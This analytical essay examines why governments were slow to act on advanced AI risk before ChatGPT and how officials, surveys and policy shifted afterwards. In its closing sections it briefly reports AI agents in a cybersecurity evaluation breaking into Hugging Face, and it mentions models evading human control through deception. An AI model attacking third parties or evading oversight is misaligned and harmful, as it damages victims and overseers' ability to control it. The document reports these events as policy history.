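Critics of this network argue nearly the opposite, that it had too much power. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, wrote to federal agencies about the use of the personnel act to hire "AI fellows". He argued that the fellows might be shaping policy to benefit the funders of their home organisations, and named Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supports Open Philanthropy. The Washington Examiner also reported on documents about Buchanan's appointment that it had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. It argued that Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic at about the time Matheny and Buchanan entered the White House, that Buchanan then helped design the chip controls, and that Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep such controls.

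Buchanan replied that he had strictly followed the law and ethics rules, and that he reported to nobody outside the White House. He pointed out that President Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The Examiner also acknowledged that donors often support people who already agree with them. In 2025 Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

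The documents establish who hired Buchanan and who paid him, but they don't show a funder giving instructions. The government reimbursed his salary, so Open Philanthropy was not paying for his White House work. Anthropic's letter came more than two years after the 2022 chip controls, so it shows that the company liked the policy, not that it had asked for it. Even so, a single donor held shares in a company the policy could affect while financing much of the expertise the government drew on, and officials should disclose ties like these.

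The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* made a broader accusation in March 2024. It pointed to the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that Matheny had gone on to lead, which received $25 million from Open Philanthropy and played a part in President Biden's executive order on AI. The article later had to correct its account of RAND's part in the order. It also said that the people it accused believe AI will become conscious, but the argument about loss of control does not require this. Nearly all its examples date from 2023 or later.

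The policy record from the years before ChatGPT does little to support the charge that people from this network captured the White House to promote their concerns about advanced AI risk. Capture should have left some trace in White House documents, but its main publication on AI dealt with discrimination and faulty software. The chip controls were a success for Buchanan and his colleagues, but the government justified them by citing Chinese military power and left American laboratories alone.

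### Whether louder advocates would have been heard

Few people in Washington were in a position to speak out loudly. One member of the network, after a year and a half in the city, knew 10 to 20 people there who worked mainly on AI policy and had met about a hundred others. Most of them had started before 2022. The core group before ChatGPT was therefore probably one or two dozen people, with several dozen more who were less involved, and these figures include people who worked on chips or China. The same person thought people in this group typically put the chance of extinction at 0.5 to 10 per cent, compared with 30 per cent or more among people on LessWrong. Some of those who seemed to hold back may therefore have been less worried.

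Few of the people who were worried about advanced AI were advocates. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* puts the ratio in American AI safety well after ChatGPT's release at about 3.6 researchers to each advocate. At that ratio, a core of 20 people would have included about four advocates.

But a campaign aimed at Congress would not have needed many more advocates. One adviser at ControlAI, the British group that later briefed legislators about extinction, met more than 70 of them within months. At that rate, eight people could meet all 535 members of Congress in the same time. A campaign before ChatGPT would probably have needed more people, because American legislators are harder to reach and the legislators ControlAI met had all heard of ChatGPT. Still, CSET alone had received enough money to pay eight people for many decades, which suggests that the field lacked advocates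 largely because of how it chose to spend its money.

Members of Congress might not have listened anyway. In July 2017 Elon Musk, then probably the best-known technologist in the world, told a meeting of American governors that AI was a risk to civilisation's existence and that they should regulate it early. Governor Doug Ducey of Arizona replied that he was surprised to hear a call for rules before anybody knew what they were dealing with. No state is known to have set up an office for the risk afterwards. In Britain, Dominic Cummings, who had followed the debate about AGI for years, was the prime minister's chief adviser until November 2020, but the government had no team on advanced AI risk when he left.

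The former White House staffer Dean Ball told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that democratic government is "sort of meant to be reactive", because the public should have an impulse first and the government should respond to it. On that view, a campaign in 2021 would have been too early because the public had nothing to react to. Grace offers some evidence the other way. Before the pandemic she often talked about AI risk with Uber drivers and other strangers, and she could not remember ever having trouble. But a driver can easily agree with a passenger, and she noted that people who accepted the problem did not seem to think it was the world's most pressing one.

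The four fears were also mainly reasons not to demand a slowdown or start a public campaign. They were much weaker reasons not to ask for a small monitoring team, which would have imposed no rules, given neither party much to fight over, and threatened no researcher's work. Whittlestone and Clark did ask for something like it in a public paper in August 2021, but no group went back to the same officials every few months until somebody agreed to pay for it.

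## What the reaction to ChatGPT shows

ChatGPT changed some of the conditions behind the delay but not others. After its release on 30 November 2022, anybody could talk to a capable language model. But OpenAI released it without a technical paper, no government gained an office or a budget, and people worried about advanced AI did not begin a public campaign for another four months. What officials did next therefore tests the five explanations, because each implies that different people should have acted at different times.

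| Explanation | Who should have moved | How fast | What should have stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials could not see what the laboratories saw | Officials with technical staff, who could now try the best models | Within weeks of GPT-4's release in March 2023 | The views of people who already knew about GPT-4 |
| Officials and researchers lacked a common language | Officials who heard the risk in familiar terms | Gradually, as explanations improved | Officials' indifference to words such as "alignment" |
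| No office was responsible | Agencies with a related mandate | Slowly, since a chatbot gives nobody a legal duty | Inaction wherever the subject still had no home |
| Officials judged the evidence reasonably | Officials who followed expert opinion | In step with new evidence and expert forecasts | Reluctance to impose costly rules on weak systems |
| The people who were worried held back | Officials who heard the new public warnings | Soon after those warnings, in spring 2023 | Almost everything before the warnings |

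These predictions are rough, because nobody wrote them down before the event and two or more of the causes could have worked together. GPT-4, the open letters and Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google also came within six months of ChatGPT's release, so a change in 2023 may have had another cause.

### Local officials before and after

The best before-and-after evidence comes from local officials, whom AI safety researchers had hardly tried to reach. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys of elected officials in American counties, municipalities and townships. CivicPulse, a non-profit that polls such officials, collected 524 complete responses between 1 April and 29 May 2022. It put the same questions to a new sample of 504 between 9 May and 20 June 2023.

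| Answer | Spring 2022 | Spring 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Government should regulate AI: all officials | 56% | 74% |
| Government should regulate AI: Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| Government should regulate AI: Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| AI's overall effect until 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |
| AI's overall effect until 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |

Chance is a poor explanation for the rise in support for regulation. If both samples were random, the standard error of the difference is:

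√(0.56 × 0.44 / 524 + 0.74 × 0.26 / 504) ≈ 0.029

The increase of 18 percentage points is about six times that, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 12 to 24 points. A change in the mix of parties cannot explain the increase either, because the second sample had slightly more Republicans, who were less keen on regulation. The gap between the parties halved from 32 points to 16, though the difference between their increases was not statistically significant.

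More surprisingly, Hatz and colleagues found no significant change in officials' expectations about 17 particular effects of AI, including surveillance, misinformation, jobs and the chance of a war between great powers, or in their views on 15 specific policies. Although many more officials wanted the government to regulate AI, they did not clearly expect any particular harm more than before or favour any particular remedy more. The researchers could have missed small changes, since each official saw only 10 of the questions about effects and 5 of those about policies.

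The answers about the period to 2100 fit this pattern less well, because an official who moves from a positive to a negative view has changed her mind. These figures come from the preprint that Hatz and colleagues released in January 2025. They also used the question to measure the results of an experiment in which groups received different treatments, and they moved it to a supplement when they published the article in October. The question therefore deserves less weight than the one on regulation.

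In the published article, 54 per cent of officials across both years did not feel adequately informed to make decisions about AI. That pooled figure cannot show whether the share changed between the two years, but Hatz and colleagues also broke the answers down by year. They concluded that increased attention to AI had "not yet translated into greater confidence or preparedness". If they are right, support for regulation rose sharply among officials who felt no better equipped to write it, and the visibility of AI mattered more than information about it.

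Local officials are a good test because most of the other explanations barely apply to them. Nobody had briefed a township supervisor in Ohio on alignment, or withheld a briefing for fear of starting an arms race. She probably changed her mind for the same reasons as her neighbours, who had tried a chatbot or seen one on the news.

For the same reason, her answer is weak evidence of what a national security adviser would think. Hatz and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to state or federal officials or to other countries, and 57 per cent of their respondents thought their own government was unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years. All the questions concerned AI in general, and none of the 17 effects was loss of control or human extinction. Three of the four authors worked with the Centre for the Governance of AI, and the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker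 concerned with risks from advanced AI, paid for the work. Those ties could be a source of bias, although an independent organisation collected the answers and the authors filed their analysis plan in advance.

### What governments did in 2023

Members of Congress also proposed more bills related to AI, with 88 in 2022 and 181 in 2023, according to the AI Index figures that Hatz and colleagues cite. State legislators introduced 191 in 2023, an increase of 440 per cent, which implies about 35 the year before. They enacted 14 of the 191, mostly on particular problems such as profiling, police use of AI and faked political advertisements.

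Part of the federal increase is probably due to the congressional calendar. A new Congress began in January 2023, after all unfinished bills had lapsed, and members usually introduce more bills in the first year of a Congress than in the second. Introducing a bill also requires little of its sponsor. The counts are therefore good evidence that politicians wanted to be seen working on AI, but much weaker evidence that they had accepted the arguments about advanced AI risk.

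The timing of the main events gives a better idea of who responded to what.

| Date | Days after ChatGPT | Companies and researchers | Governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 March 2023 | 103 | | Britain promises a taskforce on foundation models |
| 14 March | 104 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 | |
| 22 March | 112 | The Future of Life Institute publishes a letter calling for a six-month pause | |
| 24 April | 145 | | Britain gives the taskforce £100 million |
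| 1 May | 152 | Hinton explains why he has left Google | |
| 4 May | 155 | | Vice-President Harris meets four chief executives |
| 16 May | 167 | | Sam Altman of OpenAI testifies to a Senate subcommittee |
| 30 May | 181 | The Center for AI Safety publishes a one-sentence warning about extinction | |
| 30 October | 334 | | President Biden signs an executive order on AI |
| 1–2 November | 336 | | Britain hosts the Bletchley summit; Britain and the United States announce AI safety institutes |

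On 4 May, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google met ten senior officials, including the national security adviser and the commerce secretary. President Biden dropped in. According to the White House, they discussed the need for companies to tell policymakers and the public more about their systems, for ways to check that those systems were safe, and for protection against attackers. The first two needs were close to what Whittlestone and Clark had asked for in 2021.

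Officials were less specific about the danger. They spoke of "current and potential risks" to safety, security, civil rights, privacy, jobs and democratic values, and did not mention loss of control. Five months after ChatGPT's release, they asked the companies' leaders to follow the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* and NIST's risk framework, both of which the government had designed before the release.

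The Senate hearing twelve days later showed that interest in AI risk had grown faster than knowledge of it. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, read out Altman's written warning that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs. Altman answered the question about jobs and did not correct him. Another witness, the psychologist Gary Marcus, had to point out that Altman had never said what his worst fear was. Altman then said he feared the industry would "cause significant harm to the world".

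That exchange supports two explanations. A well-prepared senator had a plainly worded sentence about extinction in front of him and took it to be about a familiar problem. The person who had written the sentence, with dozens of cameras on him, did not correct the misunderstanding.

By the autumn, governments had become much more direct. President Biden's order of 30 October required reports on very large models, and its definition of a dangerous model included any that could evade human control through deception. Two days later, eleven months after ChatGPT's release, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. They agreed that the most capable models could do serious, "even catastrophic", harm. Among the causes they named problems of control and of alignment with human intent, using terms that came from researchers.

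### Separating ChatGPT from what followed it

Some early government responses were clearly reactions to ChatGPT. In January 2023 Representative Ted Lieu of California introduced a resolution, written by ChatGPT, that urged Congress to look into AI. At the end of March the Italian data protection authority blocked the service for about a month over its handling of personal data. The regulator moved quickly because it had a specific product, a familiar kind of complaint and a law to apply, but its concern was privacy rather than advanced AI risk.

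The order of events in Britain is the most informative. The government promised its taskforce in a review of foreign and defence policy the day before OpenAI released GPT-4, and more than a week before the pause letter, so neither can have prompted the promise unless ministers knew about them in advance. In April the government said the taskforce would help Britain build and adopt safe models of its own, which was partly a plan to compete. Safety became the main concern only later. On 24 May Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and their discussion covered existential threats. In June he put Ian Hogarth in charge of the taskforce. Hogarth was an investor who had published an essay in April calling for a slowdown in the race to "God-like AI". By November the taskforce had become the AI Safety Institute.

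On this evidence, ChatGPT made the British government want a team for large models, and events the following spring helped decide what the team would work on. These two steps fit different explanations. Ministers decided they wanted the team without any public campaign, while the choice of its work looks more like a response to better models and to people who had begun to speak openly.

The American sequence is harder to interpret. The White House meeting was only three days after Hinton's interview, so officials must have begun arranging it before the interview appeared. It came seven weeks after GPT-4 and six weeks after the pause letter, which is enough time for either to have influenced it. But it may also have been a response to ChatGPT that took five months to organise, as government responses routinely do. The dates alone cannot establish what prompted the meeting.

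Hinton probably had the most effect on people who had trusted expert opinion. He had done some of the most important early work on the methods behind large language models, and he told the *New York Times* that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. An official who had relied on such forecasts in 2021 now had good reason to revise her view. The extinction statement at the end of May gave her another, since the heads of the three main laboratories signed it alongside leading academics.

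The local survey cannot separate these influences either. Its second wave began eight days after Hinton's interview, and officials were still answering when Altman testified and the extinction statement came out. Hatz and colleagues say they cannot rule out causes other than ChatGPT.

### Attention after 2023

If a lack of information or publicity had been the main obstacle, governments should have kept getting more serious about the risk as both became plentiful. Companies published long reports on their models' dangerous abilities, safety institutes tested some of those models before release, and newspapers covered the subject daily.

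In October 2024 Daniel Colson nevertheless wrote in TIME that policymakers in Washington had "mostly dismissed AGI" as marketing hype or a vague metaphor. Gooen had guessed almost the same thing about governments in 2021. Colson ran the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for stronger rules, and his case was more urgent if Congress was inattentive. He named no policymaker who had dismissed the idea, and his article also contains evidence of change. In September 2024 Blumenthal, who sixteen months earlier had taken a warning about extinction to be about jobs, chaired a hearing with former OpenAI insiders. He said that AGI was "very far from science fiction" and that the latest predictions put it one to three years away.

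The witnesses used the industry's own terms, so better wording does not explain the senators' position. Helen Toner, who had explained specification with a robot and a mug in 2021, now told them that the companies were treating AGI as "an entirely serious goal". William Saunders, who had recently left OpenAI, testified that for long periods he and hundreds of other employees could have stolen the company's most advanced models. Senator Josh Hawley said he valued the witnesses because they knew the companies from inside and did not share the executives' interest in painting a rosy picture. Their independence seems to have mattered more to him than their vocabulary.

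American policy then moved the other way. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump revoked the Biden order. The next month Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety, and in June the Commerce Department dropped the word "safety" from its institute's name. The institute kept testing models, so officials could still see what companies were building, but the new leaders had different aims for AI policy. The European Union kept to its course, and its rules for makers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025.

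The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) reports on a meeting the organisation held at the Capitol in September 2025. About 80 people from government, industry and research attended, including Representatives Lieu and Bill Foster. They agreed that awareness of advanced AI risk was growing. But the US government's efforts were still fragmented and mostly concerned with existing systems, and it had no robust contingency plans for more dangerous ones.

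Their proposals were strikingly close to the complaints of 2021:

- Companies should have secure channels for telling the government about incidents and emerging risks.
- Agencies should define advanced AI by what it can do, such as automating research, because confusion over "AGI" made planning difficult.
- A central hub, modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center, should bring together intelligence and planning on the risk.
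- Defence and intelligence officials should rehearse scenarios that include loss of control.

The specialists had settled little among themselves, including what AGI meant. One speaker described it as the equivalent of millions of programmers, limited only by computing power. Another spoke of "deception machines" that would leave governments in a permanent fog, and a third described systems that "automate the process of automation". A congressional aide could have left with three quite different ideas of what to prepare for. Estimates of when AGI would arrive ranged from within the decade to 20 years, and some participants argued that it was too distant or too incoherent to deserve sustained attention.

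The Future of Life Institute helped organise the event and paid for it, so the guests were probably more worried than Washington as a whole. That makes their account of growing awareness less reliable. Their account of missing plans is more credible because it is specific and the officials present could have contradicted it.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (AFP, August 2026, *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report*). This was a harsher test than ChatGPT because it was an actual failure of control with an identifiable victim, though it fell far short of a catastrophe.

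Hawley opened an inquiry in September, as Axios (September 2026) reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which the Associated Press (September 2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. Five days later Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo (October 2026) in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar*.

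Within twelve weeks of the attack, the government had named somebody to handle a risk that nobody had been responsible for in 2021, but it still had not required the companies to do anything.

### Which explanations gain and which lose

The reaction to ChatGPT weakens the claim that officials were slow because they lacked information. ChatGPT closely resembled models that OpenAI already sold, so technical advisers learned few new facts from it. Yet politicians and local officials reacted to it, and the British government promised a team before GPT-4 was public. Before ChatGPT, they had lacked experience of the technology and the knowledge that voters and colleagues had experienced it too.

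The language explanation holds mainly for individuals. Blumenthal made a mistake of this kind at a hearing in May 2023, and the same thing could easily have happened in dozens of private briefings. But officials learned the words once they wanted to use them. Governments wrote "alignment" into the Bletchley Declaration within six months of that hearing, and by 2026 an American president was naming a government body after superintelligence.

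Britain and the United States could probably also have set up a dedicated office earlier, since both created institutes in 2023 without waiting for a new law. The institutional explanation accounts better for where the work went than for why it started late. American officials gave the new testing and reporting duties to the Commerce Department, which already had suitable offices. The 2025 complaint about fragmentation also suggests that creating an office does not ensure that it can direct the others.

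Those who think officials judged the evidence reasonably can point to 2023. Governments became more worried at about the same time as Hinton and many other researchers, as officials who follow expert opinion should. Between 2022 and 2023, researchers' forecasts in AI Impacts' surveys moved more than a decade earlier. Later years fit this view less well, because by 2025 the systems were far more capable and expert forecasts had moved earlier again, yet the American government was doing less about the risk than at the end of 2023. A defender could say that the new administration gave more weight to competition with China. That may be a legitimate choice, but it reflects priorities rather than new evidence about AI.

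The evidence better supports people who wish they had spoken up earlier. The warnings of spring 2023 did not bring the ridicule that many had expected, and Sunak put one of the people who had issued them in charge of his taskforce. Support for regulation rose among local officials in both parties, although advocates had feared that publicity would make AI a partisan cause. But all this happened after ChatGPT, and the same warnings might have been ignored in 2021. One of the old fears also proved justified. In November 2024, a congressional commission on China recommended developing AGI through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.
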